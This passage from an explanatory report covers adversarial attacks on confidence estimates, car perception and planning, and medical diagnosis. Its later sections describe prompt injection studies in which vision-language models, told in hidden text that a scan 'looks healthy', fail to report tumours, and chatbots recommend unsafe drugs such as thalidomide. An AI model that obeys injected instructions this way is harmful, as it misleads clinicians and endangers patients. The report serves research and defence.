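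The attacks in Dang and colleagues' experiments did far less damage than the ideal attack. The ECE of a model corrected by temperature scaling rose from about 0.045 to 0.089 on Cora and from about 0.055 to 0.135 on PubMed, both networks of scientific papers. The attacker could add or remove only links that involved the target, which is a realistic limit for a fraudster. Dang and colleagues argue that such attacks force organisations to rely on costly human review, but they do not measure that cost.

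*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes Mirage, an attack in which someone who controls a model makes it give low confidence to a chosen region of inputs. A dishonest lender could use it to refuse or delay a particular group of applicants while appearing merely cautious. In tests on face images and tabular data, a weaker version of the attack was harder to detect but less useful to the attacker, because it separated the chosen group from everyone else less clearly.

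### When a language model states its confidence

Many users of large language models see only the model's text, so they ask it to state its confidence as a percentage. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes in wording could lower this percentage. Some attacks replaced words in the question with synonyms or added typos. Others added a phrase to the standing instructions, which would affect every later question.

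The largest fall in average confidence was about 30 percentage points, but most were much smaller. On medical exam questions, random changes to words lowered the average confidence of the smaller version of Llama 3 from 88% to 83%. When the researchers asked the same model to rate each step of its reasoning, its average confidence fell from 58% to 44%. GPT-4o's average fell by 5 to 7 points in a smaller set of tests. All of these models are now old, and the researchers tried only to lower confidence.

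Even a small fall in confidence can change a decision when the threshold for acting is low. In the tumour example, the clinic could discharge the patient only if the model were more than 98% confident that the lesion was benign. If the clinic treated the model's confidence as a probability, a fall from 99% to 95% would lead to a biopsy.

The attacks also changed many answers, including an average of 42% of the originally correct ones in the tests of random word changes on the two main models. Stated confidence depended much less on the question than the answer did. Obadinma and Zhu removed words from the questions one at a time, starting with the most important, and average confidence changed by less than 15 points even when most of the question was gone.

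That steadiness is dangerous when the answer is wrong. On sentences that other researchers had altered to fool language models, accuracy fell but stated confidence changed by at most 5%. An attacker who wants a confident wrong answer may therefore need to change only the answer. With this kind of model too, a clinic could not rely on low confidence to reveal an attack.

### How far the attacker must move the score

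The decision rules in the tumour example differ in how far an attacker has to push a score before the clinic discharges the patient. Percentages are a poor measure of this distance, because a fall from 2% to 1% halves the risk while a fall from 51% to 50% hardly changes it. Log-odds are more suitable. For a probability p,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In a two-class network, the log-odds are the difference between the two raw outputs before the network converts them into probabilities. A lesion with a clean score of 30% has log-odds of −0.85. The table gives the fall in log-odds that each rule requires.

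| Decision rule | Discharge below | Log-odds at that score | Fall needed from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable label | 50% | 0 | None |
| VaR at 95% | 5% | −2.9 | 2.1 |
| Expected loss | 2% | −3.9 | 3.1 |
| Expected loss with a second reading | 0.6% | −5.1 | 4.3 |
| CVaR over the worst 5% | 0.1% | −6.9 | 6.1 |

Under the CVaR rule, the cancer score must fall about twice as far before the patient is discharged as under the ordinary expected-loss rule. A clinic that ignored the losses and acted on the most probable label would discharge this patient even without an attack. An attack that many researchers would call a success may also fail to prevent a biopsy. Ledda and colleagues describe one that raised confidence in a wrong label above 95%. At 95% confidence in "benign", the cancer score is still 5%, and the expected-loss rule recommends a biopsy.

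Patients who start near the threshold have less protection. From a clean score of 4%, the log-odds need to fall by only 0.7 for a discharge under expected loss, 1.9 with a second reading and 3.7 under CVaR. An attacker who could lower any score's log-odds by 5 could get patients discharged whose lesions had clean scores of up to about 75% under expected loss, 47% with a second reading and 13% under CVaR.

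A fall of 6.1 is not necessarily twice as hard to achieve as a fall of 3.1, because the difficulty depends on how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the image. The experiments on confidence suggest that they can respond very strongly. The table compares rules that act on the same classifier and does not show whether a particular attack would succeed.

Greater caution about missed cancers also makes false alarms easier to cause. If a benign lesion has a clean score of 0.05%, an attacker must raise its log-odds by 3.7 to cause a needless biopsy under expected loss, but by only 0.7 under CVaR. When a second reading is available, a rise of 2.5 is enough to add the patient to the radiologists' queue. Each of these errors does much less harm than a missed cancer, so the trade-off may be worthwhile, but it helps an attacker who wants to overload the clinic.

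Once the score has crossed the threshold, no rule in the table offers further protection. Suppose an attacker lowers a lesion's score from 30% to 0.09%. The clinic then calculates an expected loss of 0.045 for discharge, but the true figure is 15, compared with 0.70 for a biopsy. CVaR gives more weight to the worst outcomes, but it calculates that weight from the same false probability. A conformal prediction set is also vulnerable, because attacked cases no longer resemble the cases used to set its cut-off.

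## When attacks on perception change what a car does

A clinic usually decides once about a scan, so an attacker needs to push only one score across the threshold. A car photographs a stop sign dozens of times as it approaches, so hiding the sign in just one frame doesn't change what the car does. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses 21 papers to trace how an altered input leads to a failure of the whole vehicle, a process that can be interrupted at several points.

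A tracker can carry an object through a few missed frames by predicting its position from its past movement. Radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a pedestrian the camera misses, but they are little help in reading a sign. A map may already contain a stop sign that the camera misreads, and a cautious planner may slow down at the junction anyway. Not every car has all of these protections. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) looked at 13 popular US brands that offer sign reading and found that the manuals and websites for 12 of them mention only a camera.

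### Why one missed frame is not enough

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph. It can detect the sign from 30 metres away and needs 15 metres to stop. At 20 frames a second, its camera captures about 22 frames of the sign before the car has to brake. If a patch hides the sign in 70% of frames and the frames are independent, the chance that it hides the sign in all 22 is 0.7²², or about 1 in 2,600. Even if the car waits for three detections before it acts, the chance of getting fewer than three is only 2%. To have an even chance of hiding the sign throughout, the patch would have to work in about 97% of frames.

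As with missed pedestrians, errors in consecutive frames are not independent, so the same 70% can mean very different things.

| When the patch works | Share of frames missed | Chance that the car never detects the sign in time |
|---|---|---|
| At random, independently in each frame | 70% | 0.04% |
| In every frame on 70% of approaches, and never on the rest | 70% | 70% |
| On every approach, but only in the last 70% of the frames | 70% | 0% |

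We can infer little about how an adversarial patch affects driving from its average success rate per frame unless we also know the distances at which it works and how many frames in a row it succeeds.

### High misdetection with unchanged driving

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs with adversarial patches, stood them at the roadside, filmed them along the direction of travel at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the signs. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates, a tracker, a planner and ordinary speed and steering controllers. They tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed, and the car never crossed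 the stop line.

The most effective attack had an average success rate of 71% against YOLO v2, the old detector it targeted. The detection rates by distance show that this average means little.

| Distance | Clean sign detected | Patched sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% |
| 20–45 m | 0% | about 0% |

The average gives equal weight to nine distance ranges, and in five of them the detector could not detect even a clean sign. Averaged the same way, its miss rate for the clean sign was 66%. The patch had a clear effect only in the last ten metres, when a car at these speeds should already be braking. A newer detector, YOLO v3, still detected a patched sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so its tracker registered the sign early enough for the car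 to stop.

The simulation may have made the car look somewhat safer than it was. Within each distance range, the simulation dropped detections independently at random, so the tracker still got a fresh detection every few frames. If a real patch blocks detection for many frames in a row, the tracker could lose the sign even when the average rate of missed detections is the same.

The same researchers then designed patches for the whole car instead of the detector, accounting for how large the sign appears as the car approaches and how much distance the car needs to stop. This raised the violation rate by around 70 percentage points. The earlier attacks had failed largely because they worked at the wrong distances, and an attacker who knows the car's stopping distance can correct that.

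### Production cars that keep signs in memory

In a 2024 study, Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They drove the cars at 5 mph past patched stop signs and speed-limit signs on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches on public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. The attack failed in all three attempts for 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. The other two combinations both involved the same car, and the patches hid the stop sign from it every time. In the papers that introduced these attacks, the average success rate against detectors that the patches weren't designed on was 52%.

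One possible reason is that some cars store a sign as soon as they detect it. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A tracker typically drops an object within three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

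Memory has opposite effects on the two main kinds of attack. A hiding attack has to work the whole time the sign is in view, because a single detection is enough to store it. An appearing attack, which makes the car see a sign that isn't there, has to work only once. Write x for the attack's chance of success in each second and m for the number of seconds in view. If the seconds are independent, then

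chance of hiding a real sign = xᵐ,

chance of planting a false one = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ.

For a sign in view for five seconds, this gives the following results.

| Success in each second | Real sign stays hidden | False sign gets stored |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 17% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to two attacks from an earlier paper. The hiding attack seemed about three times as successful as the appearing attack when measured frame by frame. But when the formulas accounted for memory, the hiding attack succeeded 45% of the time and the appearing attack 88%.

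The formulas multiply the chances for each stretch of road as if they were independent, but on real approaches they are not. If an attack tends to work either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding a sign is easier than the formulas imply and planting a false one is harder. Tests on real cars suggest that attacks do behave this way, since every combination either succeeded in all three trials or failed in all three.

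Memory cannot be the main reason for all 28 failures, because the one car without it resisted every patch and the only car that the patches fooled had it. The patches may have transferred badly to detectors that the patch designers had never seen.

### False and altered signs on real roads

A third kind of attack makes a car read one sign as another. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) altered speed-limit signs using only shades of grey, so that the changes might pass for wear or sun damage. The signs fooled a production car's sign reader in drive-by tests. Such an attack has to work from far away if the car keeps its first reading, or close to the sign if later readings replace earlier ones.

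Recent appearing attacks are much stronger. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that resemble logos or street art but that a detector classifies as traffic signs. They drove two production cars past the pictures, ten times in each set-up, and cleared the cars' memory between runs. In 97% of the drives, the car displayed a false sign, either a 5 km/h speed limit or a warning about children crossing.

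The pictures were less convincing as camouflage. Of 121 survey participants, 21% thought they were looking at a real sign, and only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life. But an attacker may not need good camouflage if nobody has a reason to remove an odd poster.

All of these tests on production cars measured the sign reader's output, not what the car did next. A false speed limit on the dashboard has no effect unless the driver follows it or the car adjusts its speed automatically. Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving in a simulator. Their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while three earlier appearing attacks never did. The older patterns became readable only at short range, too late to affect the car, whereas the new one worked from up to 30 metres away.

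### Pedestrians carrying a patch

A moving attacker can keep a patch in view for longer. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) dressed simulated pedestrians in T-shirts printed with a red camellia, a flower whose colour and outline resemble a stop sign. Hidden in the flower was an adversarial pattern that makes a detector more likely to report a stop sign. One shirt is much smaller than a real stop sign, so in some runs they split the image between two pedestrians, who lined up to form a larger image from the car's point of view.

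The pedestrians either stood still or walked along the pavement at about the speed of the car. When they stood still, the car never stopped for a false sign. The table shows how many times in ten runs the car stopped for a false sign when they walked.

| Picture on the shirts | One pedestrian | Two pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary flower | 0 | 3 |
| Flower with adversarial pattern | 0 | 5 |

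Walking together clearly helped, but the benefit of the adversarial pattern is uncertain. The difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance. Even the difference between five and one is inconclusive, because a gap at least that large would occur about 14% of the time if the shirts had no effect. The driving program also reported stop signs more often, relative to pedestrians, when the two shirts showed the ordinary flower rather than the altered one.

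The setting also made a stop more likely. The researchers had removed a real stop sign from the junction, and the driving program tended to report stop signs there even with no pedestrians present. They chose this program because it was the only one of the 27 they examined that reliably stopped at stop signs. A program that often fails to stop for real signs would probably fail to stop for false ones too, but it would still be unsafe.

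### Patches on end-to-end planners

Many recent driving systems are end-to-end, meaning that one trained system turns sensor data directly into a planned path. They may have no separate tracker or list of detected objects to absorb a brief error. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four similar planners, which use camera images to score a fixed set of possible paths and follow the one with the highest score. These planners do not separately check whether that path would hit something. When two paths have similar scores, a small change to the image can make the planner switch from a safe path to a dangerous one.

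The researchers designed one patch for each planner, with full knowledge of how it worked, and pasted the patch onto the images of nearby vehicles in recorded drives. The table shows the share of scenes in which the chosen path led to an at-fault collision or left too little time to avoid a collision.

| Planner | Unsafe time to collision, no patch | With patch | Collisions, no patch | With patch |
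|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 4.9% | 22.8% | 1.3% | 13.6% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.5% | 10.9% | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.7% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.8% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.9% |

A patch with a random texture raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only to 2.2%, so most of the adversarial patch's effect came from its design, not from covering part of a vehicle. GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense also score each path for collision risk, but those scores come from the same camera images, and the adversarial patch made both planners several times more likely to crash.

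An attacker who could alter the camera feed itself would do far more damage. Changing each colour value in the front camera's image by at most 3% of its range led to collisions in 26% to 51% of scenes, depending on the planner.

These figures reflect bad plans more than actual crashes. The benchmark simulates each planned path without updating what the car sees or letting other drivers react. On a real road, the car would replan a fraction of a second later from a slightly different position, and the patch would have to mislead it again. Bouzidi and colleagues also recommend a final check on the chosen path, which could reject some dangerous plans.

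Simulations suggest that replanning is not always enough, even when the car keeps collecting sensor data. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested two end-to-end driving programs on a busy simulated route of 1,130 metres. They blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes like those electromagnetic interference can cause, or inserted changes that make detectors report objects that aren't there. In the worst case, the driving score fell by 99%, although the attacks did not affect lidar or any other sensor. Attacking only some of the frames still caused severe failures. Extra sensors protect a car only if its software can give them more weight when the camera images are wrong.

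### A defence for stop signs

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured how the effect of a strong stop-sign patch changes as a car gets closer. They fixed a printed patch to a real sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle. The patch had no effect between 20 and 12 metres. It hid the sign in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 metres, in all frames between 8 and 4 metres, and in 46% of frames closer than that. A car that stored the sign on first sight would have had eight metres to do so before the patch took effect, or 1.4 seconds at 20 km/h.

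Their defence randomly generates slightly different versions of the detector for each frame, so an attacker can't tune a patch to the version in use. A continuous mode runs ten versions all the time. If their results for a possible object differ strongly, the software treats this as a sign of attack and is more likely to keep the object. An on-demand mode runs extra versions only when a tracked object suddenly vanishes, to look for it. In the outdoor test, the continuous mode reduced the share of frames in which the patch hid the sign to 2.5%, and the on-demand mode to 5.8%.

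The researchers also tested the effect on stopping in a simulator, at speeds from 20 to 40 km/h. The car began to stop once it had detected the sign in three frames within a short time, including two in a row. It always stopped before the line when there was no patch. With a patch, the undefended car missed more stops at higher speeds, partly because a faster car captures fewer frames of the sign. At 40 km/h, it missed more than half of its stops even when the researchers weakened the patch slightly by matching its brightness more closely to the surroundings. With the defence in either mode, the car missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h. At 40 km/h, it still missed none in continuous mode but missed a few in on-demand mode.

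The continuous mode needs a lot of computing power. On a small computer designed for vehicles and robots, it cut the detector's speed from 67 frames a second to 5.4. In the on-demand mode, the detector ran at almost full speed when there was no attack and at about 14 frames a second during one.

Using disagreement between detectors to spot an attack is risky, because several earlier defences based on uncertainty failed once attackers took them into account. Wu and colleagues therefore tested their own system against adaptive attacks. On a set of stop-sign images, an ordinary patch defeated the continuous mode 19.5% of the time, and the best adaptive patch did so 25.7% of the time. Patches that also tried to make the detectors agree did worse, because hiding the sign conflicted with keeping the detectors in agreement. These results are encouraging, but outside researchers with more time may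 find better attacks.

The defence was weaker on equipment that its designers did not control. In a third-party vehicle security challenge, with a different camera on a vehicle travelling at 20 km/h, two patches hid the sign from the undefended detector in 76% and 72% of frames. With the defence, they still hid it in 22% to 34% of frames. Whether a car would have missed the sign depends on how those frames were grouped. The defence also does nothing against false signs.

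### Needless stops and missed hazards

The false signs and patterned shirts caused needless stops, while the stop-sign patches and attacks on planners made cars miss real hazards. In the pedestrian example, a needless stop has a loss of 1 and driving on towards a pedestrian has a loss of 1,000. An attack that needlessly stops half of all passing cars therefore adds a loss of 0.5 per car, while one that hides a pedestrian from one car in 100 adds 10 per car.

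A missed stop sign harms someone only if another person is in the way. If that happens once in every 100 missed stops, and a collision has a loss of 1,000, the average loss from a missed stop is 10.

An engineer can use these losses to compare rules for accepting a sign. Suppose a car stores a sign only after detecting it in two separate seconds out of five, rather than in just one. The table uses the earlier formulas' assumption that detections in different seconds are independent.

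| Success in each second | False sign stored, one detection needed | Two needed | Real sign hidden, one detection needed | Two needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 83% | 47% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 50% | 97% | 81% | 3% | 19% |

If the two kinds of attack are equally common and each has a 30% chance of succeeding each second, the stricter rule reduces the loss from needless stops by 0.36 and increases the loss from missed stops by 0.28, so it is slightly better. If each has a 50% chance, the reduction is 0.16 and the increase is 1.6, so the stricter rule is much worse. The best rule therefore depends on how strong the attacks are and which kind is more common, and a carmaker can't learn either from ordinary driving data.

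The loss of 1 for a needless stop is also an average over ordinary false alarms, which happen in all kinds of places, but an attacker can choose the place. A false stop sign beside a fast, busy road could cause a rear-end collision, a kind Uber's test cars often had, and the loss would be far above 1.

Some common measures don't distinguish between the two errors. The driving score used by Sahu and colleagues multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, which is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian scores 50 out of 100, the same as a car that stops halfway and harms nobody. A 99% fall in this score shows that the car drove very badly, but not whether it was dangerous or merely stuck.

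### Simulations, road tests and public roads

Researchers can let a simulated car crash hundreds of times, but the results depend on how realistic the images are and which driving software they choose. Tests on research vehicles use real cameras and motors. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) made small robot cars swerve by projecting false lane markings onto the track. The cars travelled at 1 to 2 metres per second and had one camera, no other sensors to check it against and no defences, so they lacked most of the protections of a full-size car.

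Production cars have the real hardware and software, but researchers can test only a few of them, slowly and with nobody in danger. In the car-park tests, the attack usually failed in all three attempts on a given combination, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 63% for that combination. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence that the patches transfer badly, but they don't show that a patch designed for a particular car would fail.

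Everyday driving covers far more road than any experiment, but its records rarely reveal an attack. For example, the complaints about Freightliner trucks that braked for no visible reason don't show what the sensors responded to. If a car ran a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it and hit no one, there might be no report, and the attacker could remove the patch afterwards.

Researchers carried out every attack described in this section. In the best-known deliberate interference with driverless cars on public roads, protesters in San Francisco in 2023 immobilised robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. That took no knowledge of machine learning, so someone who only wants to stop a car has little reason to design an adversarial patch.

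Current vehicle rules address such attacks mostly in general terms. UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each type of vehicle and show how they have reduced them. It sets no minimum detection rate for signs or pedestrians with adversarial patches. The United States has no equivalent binding rule, but NHTSA's voluntary 2022 guidance advises carmakers to consider altered road signs and interference with sensors. The US rule on automatic braking specifies tests with pedestrian dummies and two tests for false alarms, but none with an adversarial patch.

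## Attacks on diagnostic AI and the clinical decision

Anyone can reach a road sign, but an attacker who wants to corrupt a diagnosis usually has to get into a hospital's computers, unless they already work there or submit the image themselves. Once they can alter the scan, their task is easier than a roadside attacker's, because the altered scan stays exactly as they left it.

### Who would alter a scan

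Much of the motive for attacking diagnostic AI is financial. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that medical fraud cost the United States as much as $272 billion in 2011. American insurers often want a test result before they pay for a procedure. If a classifier supplies that result, anyone who controls its output can determine whether the insurer pays.

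A Florida dermatologist received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might try to stop such fraud by using a classifier to check that each operation is necessary. A dishonest doctor could then alter the images of borderline lesions until the classifier labeled the operations necessary. A human reviewer would struggle to prove fraud, because experts disagree about borderline lesions.

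*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) adds motives unrelated to billing. An attacker could give a political candidate a false cancer diagnosis to make them withdraw, or alter a few of a hospital's scans and demand a ransom for revealing which ones. The table combines examples from both papers.

| Attacker | Aim | Change to the image | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor paid per procedure | Payment for needless surgery | Healthy tissue looks diseased | False alarm |
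| Insurer | Fewer operations to pay for | Mild disease looks healthy | Miss |
| Drug company | A successful trial | Tumours seem to respond to the drug | Wrong measurement |
| Patient | Disability or insurance payment | An injury appears | False alarm |
| Extortionist | Ransom | Either | Either |
| Personal or political enemy | Injury, death or resignation | Either | Either |

In the tumour example, a missed cancer has a loss of 50 and a needless biopsy a loss of 1, so fraud that causes 3,000 needless biopsies does as much harm as 60 missed cancers. Needless surgery would have a larger loss than a needless biopsy. The clinic's loss matrix doesn't include the fraudster's profit, so the clinic can't use it to predict which error an attacker will choose.

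### Between the scanner and the report

A CT scanner sends its images to a workstation, which passes them over the hospital network to a central archive. Radiologists open the images from the archive and write a report for the doctor treating the patient. Mirsky and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls the archive, or the link between it and the scanners, can alter every scan, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can alter only some.

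In 2019, with a hospital's permission, researchers tested whether they could intercept images from a CT scanner. They waited one night until cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the scanner's workstation and the network and hide it under a floor panel. They could control it wirelessly from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. The scanner's images crossed the network unencrypted, and within ten minutes the device had also collected the passwords of more than 27 staff members. The hospital's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, said that its customers did not normally encrypt this traffic. Hospitals may have improved their security since then.

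Hospitals that send images to an outside AI company have more points to protect against attack. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues note in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (2025) that scans from other clinics often arrive on unprotected discs, and that a malicious browser extension could change a doctor's request before it reaches the AI.

Attacks on medical images also avoid most of the difficulties that defeated many stop-sign patches. Finlayson and colleagues observe that clinics take images with standard positioning and exposure, so the attacker needn't allow for changing light, distance or angle. But a clinic, unlike a car, usually has time to repeat a scan, compare it with older ones or order a different test.

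### Invisible changes and false tumours

Finlayson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect diabetic eye disease, a collapsed lung and melanoma, then altered the images in ways people could not see. They created these changes using the target classifier itself in the white-box tests and a separately trained network with the same design in the black-box tests.

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, white-box | Average confidence, white-box | Accuracy, black-box | Average confidence, black-box |
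|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic eye disease | 91.0% | 0% | 100.0% | 0.01% | 90.9% |
| Collapsed lung | 94.9% | 0% | 100.0% | 15.1% | 92.6% |
| Melanoma | 87.6% | 0% | 100.0% | 37.9% | 92.0% |

The confidence figures matter as much as the accuracy. White-box confidence rounds to 100.0%, so the altered melanomas must typically have scored about 0.05% or less, which is low enough for a discharge under every rule compared earlier, including CVaR with its threshold of 0.1%. In the black-box attack, average confidence was 92%. A melanoma classified as benign with 92% confidence still has a score of 8%, so the expected-loss rule recommends a biopsy. Some scores were surely much lower, but the paper doesn't give their distribution, so readers can't tell how many patients a clinic with a 2% threshold would have sent home.

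Later work has found the same weakness in other kinds of scan. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that very small changes to the images reduced the accuracy of cancer classifiers to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) describes altered X-rays that changed the classifier's output without a corresponding change in human readers' assessments. A doctor looking at such an image can therefore still reach the right diagnosis.

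Mirsky and colleagues removed that protection by changing what the scan shows. Their software cuts a small cube out of a lung scan, blanks its centre and has a neural network fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. One network, trained on cancers, fills it with a tumour, and another, trained on scans with only tiny benign nodules, fills it with tissue that looks healthy. The software then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. It needs no human help, so it could run as malware on a machine with no internet connection.

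Three radiologists read 80 scans without knowing that the researchers had altered any. They diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added tumours, and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with the tumours removed. An AI program that had won a $1 million lung-cancer competition missed 26 of the 30 removed cancers. (These are the paper's counts per patient; its text gives somewhat higher success rates for removal.) The radiologists also said that a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or biopsy and that all of them needed follow-up, so the experiment measured their clinical recommendations as well as their diagnoses.

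Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Their classifier detected 44 of 74 cancers on unaltered images. After they removed the signs of cancer, it classified 42 of those 44 as negative. After they added signs of cancer to 319 images it had correctly cleared, it classified 209 as positive. These counts use a cut-off of 50%, which is much too high for the tumour example, and the paper doesn't report how many scores also crossed that example's 2% cut-off.

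### Hidden instructions to medical AI

Newer medical systems often use vision-language models, which answer in words. An attacker can manipulate these models without calculating pixel changes. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker adds an instruction to the input and the model follows it.

Clusmann and colleagues tested hidden instructions on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers that were easy to see. The images included scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They hid a request to describe the organ "but state it looks healthy" in the doctor's text, in the image or in the image before it. Some of the written instructions were tiny or almost the same colour as the background. They ran 594 attacks on four models. The share of lesions the models failed to report rose from 22% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

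Having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer did not help. Telling the model to behave ethically reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 65% to 28%, but had little effect on the other three models. All four models are now old.

An attack on surgical video can be brief or last the whole clip. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) put false text on 100 short clips. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four models tested, was right 80% of the time without an attack, 71% when the text appeared only briefly at the start and 50% when it stayed throughout. On ten clips that showed bleeding, a caption denying the bleeding cut the same model's accuracy from 100% to 77%. Text disguised as ordinary device information lowered its accuracy only to 93%, though against another model the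 disguised text worked as well as the open caption.

Those two studies measured what a model reported about an image. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) measured the treatments chatbots recommended, which are closer to the clinical action. They simulated conversations with patients and inserted hidden instructions, some of which cited invented research. Three small commercial models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the recommendation remained two turns later, after the simulated patient had asked about safety.

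The researchers then had larger models advise a pregnant patient with nausea and gave the models instructions that promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it in all five attempts and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. Five attempts per model are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that a more capable model isn't automatically safe.

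An unintentional error in a prompt can mislead a model, as an injected instruction can. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) compares answers about brain scans when the prompt contained a correct or an incorrect diagnosis or lesion location. GPT-5.4's success rate was 99.6% with the correct diagnosis, which gave away the answer, and 44.5% with the incorrect one. The success rate of a specialised model, which its developers had trained to correct false assumptions, fell only from 95.1% to 90.2%. Such training may therefore help, although the test used misleading diagnoses rather than a determined attacker's instructions.

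### From miss rates to expected loss

Clusmann and colleagues recorded whether a model reported a lesion, but not its estimated probability of cancer, so a clinic couldn't apply a 2% threshold to the result. Suppose the clinic instead discharges every patient for whom the model reports no lesion. If 40 of 1,000 patients have cancer, each percentage-point increase in the miss rate causes 0.4 more missed cancers and adds 20 to the loss.

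| Model | Miss rate, no attack | Miss rate, attack | Loss from misses, no attack | Loss from misses, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% | 700 | 1,400 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% | 340 | 1,140 |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% | 440 | 1,780 |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% | 820 | 1,840 |

Giving every patient a biopsy would result in a loss of 960, and discharging every patient would result in a loss of 2,000. Under attack, all four models have losses above 960, and two are close to 2,000. A model becomes useless when its loss reaches 960, because it then does no better than giving everyone a biopsy. An attacker could raise GPT-4o's loss to that level by altering the scans of 39% of the patients with cancer, compared with about 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

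The study couldn't measure false alarms, which would add to these losses, because all 18 patients had cancer. The lesions were also unusually obvious. In screening, where tumours are smaller, the models would probably miss more of them even without an attack.

### Can doctors recognise an altered image?

Most proposals for safe medical AI rely on a doctor to catch the AI's errors. One way to catch them is to notice that the image is false.

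Mirsky and colleagues told their three radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still missed removed cancers about 90% of the time. Adding tumours worked less often, 60% to 70% of the time, partly because one radiologist had spotted a telltale pattern. In the mammogram study by Zhou and colleagues, five breast radiologists knew only that an image might not be real, and recognised between 29% and 71% of the altered ones. After a training session with 100 pairs of real and altered images, two improved, two stayed about the same and the least experienced got worse. The radiologists didn't make a diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how many patients they would have treated wrongly.

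Image generators have since become widely available. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the radiologists' society RSNA, describes a test of 17 radiologists on 264 X-rays, half of them entirely artificial. Before the researchers told them this, 41% noticed something wrong, or seven of the 17 according to ReachMD's *Radiologists Miss Deepfake Radiographs in Reader Study* (2026). Once they knew, they distinguished real images from those made with ChatGPT with an average accuracy of 75%, regardless of years of experience. According to JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, the radiologists identified the medical findings with about 92% accuracy in real and artificial images alike, so they would usually read a forged finding as the forger intended.

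An accuracy of 75% would be of little use in a hospital, where false images are rare. If one X-ray in 1,000 were false and radiologists misjudged a quarter of the real images and a quarter of the false ones, they would flag about 333 real images for every false one they caught. They would probably stop reporting their suspicions after a few weeks.

### When the doctor follows the AI

A doctor can also catch an attack without suspecting one, by seeing a tumour that the AI missed. This works for invisible changes to the image and for hidden instructions, because both leave the tumour visible. It depends on the doctor trusting their own reading of the image over the AI's.

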